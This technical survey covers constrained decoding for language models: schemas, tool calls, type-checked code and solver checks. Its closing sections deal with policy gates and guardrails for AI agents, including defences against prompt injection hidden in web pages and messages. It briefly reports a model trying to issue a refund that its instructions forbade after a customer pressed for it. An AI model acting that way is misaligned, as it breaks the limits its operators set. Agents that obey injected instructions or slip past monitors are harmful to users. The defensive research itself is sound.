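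An ordinary schema cannot require each node to connect to at least two pins, but a decoder with more memory could, much as Zhang's automaton blocks the end token while a reference is unresolved. Satisfying the wiring rule doesn't guarantee a working circuit, however. In a subset of 45 circuits, the repair step raised the number with sound wiring from 18 to 38, but the number that ran in the simulator rose only from 35 to 41, and the number with the right components from 30 to 32. In one case, the model fixed an unconnected node by adding a resistor, and the resulting circuit did not run in the simulator. A decoder that enforced the wiring rule might have similar results, though nobody tested one here.

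### Tool calls and web requests

Language models also write calls to tools, such as a search function or a calendar. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a call names the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls without enforcement, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5 and 54.5 percent. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5 to 100 percent and accuracy from 52.0 to 57.5 percent, so about a third of the newly valid calls were correct. Verma suggests that the model had already chosen these calls correctly but written them in a form that the parser rejected.

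The benchmark also includes requests for which no tool is suitable. Without a schema, Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5 percent of these cases, Llama in 79.0 percent and Mistral in only 46.0 percent. A schema that constrains the form of a call does not prevent unnecessary calls that are correctly formed.

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested the same Llama model on a task where a schema helped a great deal. The model had to solve 100 programming problems and could test its code with a single tool, `run_tests`. In 22 cases it instead tried to call the function the problem asked it to write. Describing the tool in more detail did not help, and asking the model to state its thoughts first raised the number of wrong calls to 59. Strict mode reduced wrong calls from 22 to 0, because `run_tests` was the only tool name it allowed, and the number of problems solved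 rose from 44 to 61.

Both results are consistent with the ceiling on what enforcement can fix. In Luv Verma's test, Llama never broke the schema, so enforcement had nothing to correct. In Wang and Sang's test, the mistake was a schema violation, and the model's code was often good enough once it reached the right tool. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes a decoder that can correct a wrongly capitalized argument name but not a permitted argument value that isn't the one the user needed.

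The web-API experiments by Maninger and colleagues used much richer constraints. A web API lets one program request data or actions from another over the internet, and its provider often publishes a machine-readable list of the requests it accepts. The researchers' software translates that list into constraints that depend on what the model has already written. After the model writes a request type, the mask allows only addresses that support that type. After the address, it allows only the parameters defined for that address, and the model cannot close the parameter list until the list includes every required parameter.

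Without constraints, open models invented an average of 31 percent of the combinations of request type and address in 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. With constraints, they invented none. The average share of correct calls rose from 13 to 28 percent. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers supplied the address and the model only had to fill in the arguments. The share of calls with invented arguments fell from 39 percent to zero, and the share of correct calls rose from 26 to 57 percent. (These averages leave out models that produced no runnable code, and several such models produced some only with constraints, so the before and after figures cover slightly different models.)

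Constraints also narrowed the gap between models. When the task was to write the full call, they raised Code Llama 70B from 30 to 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the commercial model GPT-4o without constraints. The gains were smaller on 28 tasks taken from real software projects, where the models had done better without constraints, and 6 of 23 models got worse at writing full calls.

Many calls that followed the published rules were still wrong. In the first version of the tasks, 81 percent of the constrained calls ran, compared with 92 percent without constraints, which suggests that constraints can cause errors of their own. Of the constrained calls, 28 percent were correct, so about 53 percent ran and followed the rules but did not do what the task required. For example, a model can choose a real address and valid parameters but update the wrong calendar entry.

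The web-API constraints removed many errors because the provider had already written the rules down and the models often broke them. But eliminating frequent violations greatly improves correctness only if the model then produces the right content in the right format. Llama-3.1-8B broke the OrderBench schema in 31.3 percent of cases, and fixing the format made only 4.3 percent more of its records correct. In the test by Wang and Sang, by contrast, eliminating 22 wrong calls led to 17 more solved problems.

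### Recent models

Most of these results come from small or old models. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini all date from 2024, and stronger models make far fewer errors that a schema can prevent. In experiments by Biagiola and colleagues, 1,000 programs written without constraints contained 411 syntax and type errors for Gemma-2-2B, 102 for Qwen-2.5-32B and only 2 for Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B. Of the 102 errors by Qwen-2.5-32B, 66 were duplicate keys, which the study's syntax constraint doesn't prevent.

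Hedayati Pirouzan also ran the circuit tasks on a stronger model. All 150 circuits fitted the schema and had sound wiring, 99.3 percent ran in the simulator, and 95.3 percent had the right components. A schema could not have prevented any of the remaining errors. Tests on small models therefore overstate both how many errors a schema prevents and how many remain.

This doesn't mean that current models always follow a schema unaided. Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine commercial models detailed schemas in the prompt, without constrained decoding, and analysed 3,997 attempts from August 2026. The three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 broke the schema in 3.5 to 5.3 percent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 in 21.4 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 66.1 percent. (The attempts include retries after an error.)

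In 60.5 percent of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in the markers that chat programs use to display code, which a strict parser rejects. Removing the markers made only 48.0 percent of these outputs valid. Most of the others exceeded a length limit. Another common error was an identifier that began with a digit where the schema required a letter, such as `888_7th_avenue`. A decoder can enforce all these rules, so constraints are still useful for current models with demanding schemas. The study doesn't show how many of the repaired outputs would have been right, because Amit Verma did not check their content.

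Requesting structured output doesn't always produce valid output. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib et al., 2026) tested one model on the same schemas through five popular software libraries and a direct connection. All six setups requested structured output, but only 68.4 percent of the 5,400 results fitted the schema. Three of the libraries came close to 100 percent, while the other two and the direct connection did much worse. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on schemas for extracting data from web pages. The providers rejected 245 requests because of the schema, which was usually too large or used unsupported features. With strict enforcement switched off, GPT-5.6 followed the schema in 98.8 percent of completed calls.

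Models get values wrong more often than they break the required format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from texts into JSON records. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97 percent of 5,000 records, but only 82.5 percent of its values were correct, and 48.6 percent of its records were entirely correct. The scoring is harsh, since it counts "United States" as wrong when the reference answer is "American".

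The same study tested schema enforcement directly on three models with 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid records rose by 9.6 points for both Gemini models, while the share of correct values rose by 3.3 points for one and 2.2 for the other. For GPT-5.4, the share of correct values fell by 0.7 points and the share of valid records fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent. Singh and colleagues do not explain why validity fell with a feature meant to guarantee it.

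*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without constrained decoding. The models had to predict what a software system would return after an action, given the history of earlier actions. GPT-6 Astra did best, getting 49.6 percent of its predictions right. Across all 20 models, 53.2 percent of the wrong answers contained at least one wrong value, 23.0 percent only had missing or unsupported fields, and 23.8 percent had no fields to compare. A schema could at most have prevented the missing or unsupported fields. Even that would be difficult, because the fields a real system returns can depend on what happened many steps earlier.

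## Can a decoder enforce meaning as well as form?

Most errors that a schema misses are errors of content, such as a well-formed request that updates the wrong calendar. But in computer programs, some of the content also follows formal rules. A compiler can detect when a program multiplies a name by a date, and a logical formula can express the requirement that a program never divide by zero. If a decoder enforced enough of these rules while the model was writing, a separate check of the finished program might find no errors.

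### Well-typed programs

Enforcing grammar alone prevents few of the errors that stop programs from compiling. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* tested six open models on writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that on average 6 percent of compiler errors were syntax errors and 94 percent were failed type checks.

One task asks for a function that tells whether a piece of text represents an integer. CodeLlama 34B, a model from Meta, had written this much of it:

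```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number` converts the text to a number, and `isNaN` checks whether the conversion failed. `parseInt` reads a whole number from the start of a string (a piece of text). The model next chose `, 10)`. The grammar allows this, since a second argument of 10 makes `parseInt` use the decimal system. But `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string, so the finished program would not have compiled.

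Type-constrained decoding rules the choice out as follows:

1. The software records every name in the program with its type. Here `text` is a string and `num` is a number.
2. It keeps track of what the current position requires. The model is writing the first argument of `parseInt`, which must be a string.
3. When the model proposes a token, the software searches for a series of operations that would turn the unfinished expression into the required type. If it finds none, it blocks the token.

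The comma in `, 10)` would end the argument while it is still a number, so the decoder blocks it. The decoder also blocks `ber`, which would turn `num` into the undeclared name `number`. It allows `.toString()`, because every number has a `toString` function that returns a string. With its first choice blocked, CodeLlama generated `.toString()` and completed the program.

Without a limit, the search can go on forever, because in TypeScript `f`, `f.valueOf` and `f.valueOf.valueOf` can all have different types, each more complex than the last. The software therefore skips most types more complex than its starting and target types. The decoder is still sound, meaning that every program it finishes is well typed, but it is incomplete, because it sometimes blocks a token that could have led to a valid program. It also supports only part of TypeScript and requires some type annotations that the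 language leaves optional.

ChopChop, the framework by Nagy and colleagues, errs in the other direction. It works on syntax trees, which show which operation applies to which parts of a program. For each prefix, it describes all the trees that some continuation could produce. The description stays finite even when there are infinitely many trees, because it can refer to itself, as in "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". The developer supplies functions called pruners, which remove trees that break a rule, and the decoder blocks a token if no tree remains.

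No pruner can remove exactly the ill-typed programs, so ChopChop's type pruner keeps every well-typed tree and some ill-typed ones. For example, it doesn't check the argument of a function call until it knows which function the program calls. The test of the complete program at the end rejects any ill-typed program the pruner kept. A coarse viability test therefore makes ChopChop waste some work on dead ends, whereas it makes type-constrained decoding rule out some valid programs.

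Type-constrained decoding was tested on 159 short programming tasks, four times each, and on another 384 tasks once each. When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints reduced the number that failed to compile by 75 percent on the first set and 56 percent on the second. Perfect enforcement of syntax would have reduced it by 9 and 5 percent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5 percent in relative terms.

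These results come from combining a decoder with a compiler. The researchers wanted to imitate a decoder that supports the whole language, so they first let each model write without constraints and ran the official compiler on the result. They then used constraints only to regenerate the programs that failed to compile.

Many of the remaining compiler errors occurred because the model never finished. In one case, CodeLlama tried to sort a number, which is impossible. The decoder steered the model to `.toString`, and the model then kept adding operations that split, reversed and rejoined the string.

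Type constraints increased the median time per task by 39 percent on the first set and 52 percent on the second. The slowdown stays moderate because the software checks only the token the model picked, and picks another if it fails. In a test with the smallest model, the first pick passed 99.4 percent of the time. When the researchers computed a full mask by checking every token in the vocabulary, every task reached the five-minute limit.

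Nagy and colleagues compared the two systems on 72 TypeScript tasks, using three models and five levels of randomness. Out of 1,080 attempts per method, 781 programs compiled without constraints, 932 with ChopChop, and 1,035 with type-constrained decoding, which supports more of the language. ChopChop added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 that CodeLlama 13B needs on its own, more than doubling the time.

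### Programs that run without errors

A well-typed program can still crash or run forever. One way to prevent this is to simplify the programming language until well-typed programs can do neither.

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) applies this approach to a video game in which a language model invents new abilities during play. No programmer can review the code before the game runs it. The model writes in sLua, a simplified and strictly typed version of Lua, and a method called the Tree of Parsers constrains its output.

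The method gives each construct of the language, such as a loop or a definition, its own small grammar. These grammars contain blanks, which the software fills with the variables and types available at that point in the program. Where the program could continue in several ways, the tree has a branch for each, with its own parser. The decoder combines what the branches allow into a pattern for the next segment of text. After the model writes a matching segment, the software passes it to the parsers and removes the branches that the segment rules out.

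In one test, an unconstrained model wrote `local range: number = 6 + user.GetTalentLevel()`, although `user` existed only inside some earlier functions. After `6 +`, the Tree of Parsers would have allowed a number, a sign, a bracket, one of three functions defined earlier in the code, or one of two game tables, but not `user`.

The decoder also has to detect when a segment is complete. If the model has written `12`, it might go on to write `125`. The pattern therefore includes the symbol that follows the number, such as a semicolon, and the model ends the number by writing that symbol.

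Li and colleagues prove that every finished script terminates and runs without errors in the game. The proof relies on strict assumptions:

- sLua has no recursion, no lists of variable length and no references that may turn out to be empty.
- The software ends every `while` loop after 100 rounds. It also stops chains in which one effect triggers another once three are active.
- All 55 functions through which scripts act on the game finish without an error whenever their arguments have the right types.

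Li and colleagues designed the functions to satisfy the last assumption. If a function simply returned the character at a given position, a script that didn't handle an empty position would crash. Their function instead takes a piece of code and runs it only if it finds a character. The decoder doesn't check how the game implements these functions, so a bug there could still crash a script. The limit on loops can also change what a script does, since a loop that needs 150 rounds stops after 100 without warning.

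The guarantee doesn't cover scripts that are cut off before they finish. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to generate scripts for eight themes, ten times each. With constraints, Qwen succeeded more often than it did without them, and more often than an unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the failures with constraints were scripts that ran past the 1,500-token limit. In one, the model wrote a slash to start a comment. sLua doesn't allow comments, so the parser read the slash as a division sign, and the model went on to write meaningless arithmetic.

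Constraints reduced the speed from 18.89 to 7.64 tokens per second, so the same text took about two and a half times as long. They also did not produce the most top-rated work. When failed scripts got a chance of correction, 38 of Claude's 80 results scored 90 or more out of 100, compared with 33 for the constrained model. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, which may have favoured its own work.)

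### Asking a solver

The alternative to a simpler language is to track the values that variables can have. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) does this for a large part of C. It enforces three rules against errors that are common in C: a program never follows a null pointer (a reference to nothing), never divides by zero and never reads a variable that has no value yet.

These rules are path-sensitive, which means that the same expression can be safe or unsafe depending on what has happened before it. Take this function:

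```c
int share(int num) {
  if (num == 0) return 0;
  return 16 / num;
}
```

The division is safe because the function returns earlier if `num` is zero. Without the second line, a decoder that enforces the rule must not let the model use `num` as the divisor.

To find this out, the software builds a syntax tree of the unfinished program, with holes where the missing parts will go. The developer has attached conditions to each grammar rule. For example, the rule for division requires that the divisor is not zero. The software translates the tree and its conditions into logical formulas in which the holes are unknowns, and sends them to a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy formulas. The solver has to determine whether the holes can be filled so that no run of the program violates a condition. If they can't, the decoder blocks the token.

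Maghera and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete relative to an ideal oracle. The oracle is the procedure that determines whether the holes can be filled to give a valid completion, and an ideal one is always correct and never returns "unknown". The theorem therefore shows that the translation into formulas introduces no errors. It doesn't show that a real solver can answer every question, and no solver can when the rules are sufficiently rich.

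In practice, a solver sometimes runs out of time. In the system's conservative mode, the decoder then blocks the token, which preserves soundness but can exclude valid programs, much as the limited type search can. In speculative mode, the decoder allows the token and queries the solver again when the program is longer. The model can keep writing, but the prefix may already contain a violation. If the solver still has no answer when the program is complete, the program's safety is unproven, and an operator who needs the guarantee has to reject it.

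Maghera and colleagues tested the system on 161 short programming tasks and describe its computational overhead as modest. In one task, the model wrote a function that receives a list called `arr` and began it with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if `arr` is a null pointer. The decoder later let the model write `arr[` to read from the list. When the researchers removed the `assert` line, the decoder blocked the bracket.

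The function obeys the rule by halting the program when it receives a null pointer, which its user may regard as a crash. C developers can also switch off all `assert` lines in release builds, which removes the protection. The rules don't cover reading past the end of the list either, because the system has no model of the computer's memory.

### Programs equivalent to a reference

Type safety and the absence of crashes put few limits on what a program computes. ChopChop can enforce a version of a much stricter requirement, equivalence to another program. Nagy and colleagues asked models to refactor expressions in a small language, which means rewriting them without changing their results. One task starts from a formula for the distance between two points. A good answer might first name the differences between their coordinates `dx` and `dy`, and then use those names in the formula. The software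 applies rewrite rules to the original expression, such as the rule that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*. It stores the results in a compact structure called an e-graph, and the decoder allows only tokens that lead to a program in this structure.

Three models each attempted ten such tasks at five levels of randomness, for a total of 150 attempts. When the models could mark where their code began and ended, they produced an equivalent program 26 times without constraints, 39 times with the grammar alone and 124 times with equivalence enforced. With equivalence enforced, the remaining 26 attempts failed because the model did not finish a program within the limits. When the models had to write only code, they never succeeded without constraints or with the grammar alone, but succeeded 118 times with equivalence enforced.

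The failures under the grammar alone show that enforcing form guarantees little about meaning. One model wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the decoder accepted it because a row of words parses as function calls in that grammar. In another case, CodeLlama 7B rewrote the expression `start + (end - start) * scale` and left out `start +`. The resulting program had no syntax errors or undefined names. If the decoder had also enforced equivalence, it would not have let the program end there.

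This is the best example of decoding alone serving as a check, because any finished answer computes the same result as the original. But the guarantee covers only what the rewrite rules can prove. Nagy and colleagues found 8 programs among 600 from the weaker methods that one could call equivalent although the rules didn't prove it. A model could also meet the constraint without refactoring anything, by returning the original expression unchanged. And the method needs a reference program, which most people who ask for a program don't have.

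### Calling the compiler during generation

Writing a viability test for a whole programming language takes a lot of work. The software for type-constrained decoding has 11,249 lines of code and handles part of TypeScript, while the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) avoid writing such a test by calling existing compilers during generation, at points where a compiler can return a useful result.

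In decoding-time verification, the model writes freely until it reaches the end of a statement, a block or a function. The software then turns the unfinished program into a form the compiler can process and runs the checks that apply. If they all pass, it saves the text so far as a checkpoint. If one fails, it deletes the last statement, adds the error message to the model's prompt and has the model try again. If the same error keeps returning, the software deletes the enclosing block or function. After a fixed number of repeats, it stops and returns the program as it stands.

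The larger deletions matter because the cause of an error can lie well before the place where it appears. In the language Rust, a function can take ownership of a value, after which the rest of the program may no longer use it:

```rust
consume(message);
println!("{}", message);
```

The first line compiles, but the second does not because `consume` now owns the message. If the program has to print the message, the model must go back and change the first line to `consume(message.clone())`, which passes a copy. Even an exact viability test for Rust's rules would have allowed the original first line, because many valid programs begin that way and never print the message.

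Zhou and colleagues used the method to translate 300 programs from C to Rust and to add types to 150 JavaScript programs. They compared it with a method that checks only complete programs and then asks the model to revise them. With the small model Qwen3-4B and equal token limits, checking during generation raised the share of Rust programs that compiled from 72.3 to 82.0 percent, and the share of JavaScript programs that passed the final checks from 33.3 to 46.0 percent. It also used fewer tokens per program.

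18 percent of the Rust programs and 54 percent of the others still failed. Unlike a sound mask, the method doesn't guarantee that a finished program is valid, so the whole program must pass a final check to be accepted.

Strictly speaking, this is not constrained decoding, because the software never sets a token's probability to zero. The compiler is not quite an external certifier either, since it checks fragments and its error messages go back to the model. But the distinction was already unclear. Type-constrained decoding also checks a token only after the model picks it, and the Tree of Parsers handles segments of several tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that their method becomes ordinary checking after generation if the software calls the compiler only on whole programs.

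Whether the check is independent of the generating system matters more than what it is called. Anyone who receives a Rust program can run the official compiler on it without trusting the system that wrote it. The type-constrained decoder, by contrast, relies on its developers' imitation of a compiler. They wrote about 400 tests and frequently compared the imitation's behaviour with the official compiler's, but differences may remain. Running the official compiler on the finished program would reveal many of them with little effort.

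A check also becomes less independent when it guides the model. If the model receives the error messages and retries until the check passes, it may produce a program that satisfies the check but is still wrong. Zhou and colleagues waited until after generation to test whether the Rust translations behaved like the originals, running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. If those tests had triggered the deletions, passing them would have been weaker evidence that a translation works on other inputs.

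Access to the whole output also matters. A compiler can often check a single statement, but a test of behaviour needs at least a complete function, wherever in the system the test runs.

### Programs that obey every rule and do the wrong thing

Suppose that the model finishes the last line of `is_int` like this:

```typescript
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num.toString()) === num;
```

The symbol `===` means "is equal to", so the function returns true for "3" and false for "2.5". If the model writes `!==`, which means "is not equal to", the function does the reverse. Both versions are well typed, terminate and cause no runtime error, so a decoder that enforces all these properties would allow either one.

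Such mistakes are common in the test results. With type constraints, Qwen2.5 32B produced 636 programs for the 159 tasks, and all but 2 compiled. Only 81.8 percent passed the tests, so about 114 compiled but were still wrong. The constraints fixed 15 compiler errors. They also help with correctness, because a program that doesn't compile can't pass any test. Of 47 programs by Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B that compiled only after the decoder intervened, 32 also passed the tests.

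The same gap exists in the video game. One of the sample scripts defines a poison effect that runs `param.owner.UpdateHealth(-param.data.poison)` at the end of each turn. Without the minus sign, the poison would heal its victim. The script would still satisfy the theorem by Li and colleagues, and the player would still read that the poison does damage.

Zhou and colleagues had no behavioural tests for the JavaScript programs. Their final checks required the compiler to accept the program and a second tool to find no missing type labels. A model could pass both checks by labelling everything `any`, a type that switches off most checking.

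A sound decoder can remove the need to check the same property again, provided that its software is correct, but it doesn't replace a test of what the program does. A developer could narrow the gap by adding rules about results, and a framework such as AGDecode accepts new rules. For `is_int`, the rule would be that the function returns true exactly when the text represents an integer. Somebody then has to decide which texts represent integers. The version with `===` returns true for an empty text, because JavaScript converts it to 0, and for "1e3", which is scientific notation for 1,000. Accepting the empty text is probably a mistake, but whether accepting "1e3" is also a mistake depends on what the person who asked for the function had in mind.

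## Can a decoder enforce rules about a series of actions?

A certifier can check a finished program or refund record without looking at anything else. But many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. The model writes a call, software executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next prompt. Whether a call is allowed can depend on earlier calls and on data stored elsewhere, which may change while the model is writing. A mistaken call is also harder to correct than a mistaken token, which software can delete, because some calls do things that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

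*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who wanted to return a camera. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details. The lookup call had the right format and named a real order, but the shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer first. No schema for the call could have caught this, because the same call would have been allowed once the agent had identified the customer.

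A decoder with a record of earlier calls can enforce many rules about order and totals, provided the record is complete and stays correct until the action takes place.

### Safety properties

The theory behind such rules is older than language models. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a running program and stop it just before a step that would break a security policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done but not what it will do next. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, which means that it meets three conditions:

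- Each run either complies or doesn't, regardless of what other runs might look like.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file is a safety property. A monitor needs only two states to enforce it. The monitor starts in "no file read yet", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it blocks every message.

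The rule that a seller must provide a service once the customer has paid is not a safety property. A seller who has taken the money and done nothing may still provide the service later, so the rule is never definitely broken. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it cannot make the seller provide the service.

If the seller must deliver within 24 hours, every violation shows up at a definite moment, so the rule is a safety property. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login within three minutes of a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", because the passing of time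 completes the violation.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate looks at each action that the agent proposes, together with the actions already carried out, and then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies:

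1. It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
2. Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a cap *c* per day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

The third policy only requires the gate to store whether the user has revoked access. The second requires it to keep a running total *s* for each recipient and day, and to allow a transfer of *v* only if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. The gate also needs a clock that the agent cannot influence. The first policy is also a safety property, but applying it requires determining whether an email contains personal data, and only a fallible judge can do that. Ray's theorem takes the judge's answers as given.

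A gate enforces a policy if it never carries out a forbidden series of actions and never blocks or changes any action in a compliant one. These two requirements correspond to soundness and completeness in a decoder. Call a series of actions a good prefix if some continuation would make it comply, which makes it the counterpart of a viable prefix in a text. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and software can recognise its good prefixes. (The theorem leaves aside policies that forbid everything.)

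One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the actions so far and blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. This is enough for a safety property, because a series can break the policy only by passing through a bad prefix.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" illustrates the other half. The gate has to allow a payment, because a confirmation may follow, but it cannot take the payment back if none does. Alpay and Alpay's filter for risk events has the same problem. The general proof repeats this reasoning at every step. If a policy is not a safety property, it forbids some endless series of actions whose every beginning is also the beginning of a compliant series. There is never a reason to block the next action, so the gate carries out the whole forbidden series. Ray shows that random decisions don't help.

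After an agent sends a payment, its decoder could prevent the model from ending the run until it has written a confirmation. But the run may crash or reach its length limit first, leaving the payment sent but unconfirmed.

An edit automaton, a more powerful kind of monitor, can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. This works only when the action can be delayed, and in that case the operator might as well adopt the rule "no payment before its confirmation", a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

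Developers may also be unable to work out what their own policies forbid. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a policy in it forbids anything. Daily caps avoid this problem because their counters only go up. For a restricted language that covers caps and revocation, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time.

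### Steering tool calls with a solver

Kamath and colleagues built a gate of this kind, called Agent-C, into the process that generates an agent's calls. Developers write the policy in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after", and the software translates it into logic. For the customer with the camera, the main part of the rule becomes

$$\forall t\;\bigl(\text{call}_t = \text{look up order } o \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{call}_{t'} = \text{find user} \,\wedge\, \text{result}_{t'} = \text{owner}(o)\bigr).$$

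The agent may look up an order only if an earlier call identified the user who owns it. The owner's name need not appear in the conversation, because Agent-C reads it from the shop's database through functions that the tool's developers supply.

With open models, generation proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, while a grammar keeps the call in the right format. If an argument has the wrong type, the software deletes it and the model tries again.
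2. When the call is complete, the software reads the facts that the policy needs from the database.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and asks a solver whether any continuation of this series would satisfy the policy.
4. If one would, the software executes the call. If not, it deletes the call back to the tool's name and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

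Step 3 tests whether the series is a good prefix. The test applies to complete calls, so even here the mask enforces only the format, and a check enforces the policy.

Agent-C doesn't mask tokens when it uses closed models, because commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens. Instead, it resamples, requesting a whole call, checking it, and requesting another if the check fails. The guarantee comes entirely from checking each call before execution.

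Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The agent followed the policy in every task with both methods, so control during generation made it no safer. But with that control, it completed 42.1 percent of tasks instead of 36.5 percent in a simulated shop, and 39.3 percent instead of 36.7 percent at a simulated airline. It also wrote up to 54 percent fewer tokens, which made it cheaper to run.

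The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with two other guardrails. AgentSpec checks calls against rules that developers write in its own rule language, and DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call.

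Averaged over three open models, agents followed the policy in 37.79 percent of cases without a guardrail, 73.8 percent with DynaGuard, 82.27 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. The results for the largest of these models on the ordinary shop tasks also show how much work the agents got done:

| Guardrail (Qwen3-32B, shop tasks) | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task |
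|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C more than doubled the share of tasks completed within the policy, but nearly half of the tasks still failed. Compliance alone is a poor measure of an agent, because one that does nothing would follow most policies perfectly.

Stronger models broke the rules less often on ordinary requests. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, followed the shop's policy in 93.0 percent of ordinary tasks but only 23.5 percent of adversarial ones. In one task, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and the model tried to make the refund although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the model followed the policy in 100 percent of both kinds of task.

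The perfect score is expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C passes keeps the series compliant. A lower score would have pointed to a bug. Conformance here means conformance to the policy as written in formulas. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formula Kamath and colleagues give for this rule accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`. Unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns the card, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as conforming.

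Agent-C also accepts rules that require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. As Ray's theorem implies, Agent-C can't guarantee that the agent will take that action. If the model stops while a file is still open, the run ends with an error status, and the guarantee for completed runs doesn't apply.

### Policies inside a diffusion model

Some language models don't write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with blank or random tokens in every position and revises the whole text over many rounds. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, enforce policies in such models with a system called CoDA, which intervenes in each round:

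1. The model predicts probabilities for every position, and the software reads off the most probable text.
2. The software finds the parts of this text that the policy covers, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of a payment.
3. It suppresses tokens that don't fit a permitted value, and the model bases its next revision on the corrected prediction.

When a name consists of several tokens, the software has to treat them together. Suppose the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, and the tokens are `Al`, `ice`, `B` and `ob`. If the software allowed each token separately, the model could also write `Alob`. CoDA therefore stores the complete names in a tree, like the one for the refund records. If CoDA corrects the name of a tool, it can also clear the arguments that the model had written for the old one.

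CoDA is meant to protect agents from hostile instructions hidden in the messages and web pages they read. Its policy lists the tools a task may use and the values allowed for sensitive arguments. The operator sets this policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, so hidden instructions cannot change it. They can at most steer the agent towards other actions the policy allows.

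Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, against attackers who could adapt to the defence. They compared hand-checked policies with automatic ones. A language model drafted the hand-checked policies, and people revised them over several rounds. For the automatic ones, a language model chose the policy once, from the user's request and a description of the tools, and nobody reviewed it.

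With hand-checked policies, no attack succeeded in any of the four settings, for either of the two diffusion models tested. Automatic policies did less well, especially in banking. The following results are for the stronger of the two models:

| Policy (banking tasks) | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Hand-checked, enforced in every round | 0% | 44.4% |
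| Hand-checked, enforced only in the last round | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, from three different models | 9.0–12.5% | 50.7–54.9% |

The software enforced both kinds of policy in the same way, so the successful attacks must have gone through gaps in the automatic policies. The automatic policies were also less restrictive, and the user got more done with them. Writing a good policy is hard partly because the necessary facts may be missing at the start. In the banking tasks, CoDA allows payments only to recipients that it can derive from the user's request and existing account records. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, CoDA can't derive a permitted recipient, so it stops restricting who can be paid.

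Enforcing the hand-checked policy only in the last round is similar to filtering a nearly finished text. It stopped the banking attacks as well as enforcing the policy in every round did, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks. In the messaging tasks, 1.6 percent of attacks got through, and the agent completed about half as many tasks as it did with enforcement in every round. As with Agent-C, intervening early mainly helped the agent find a permitted action that was also useful.

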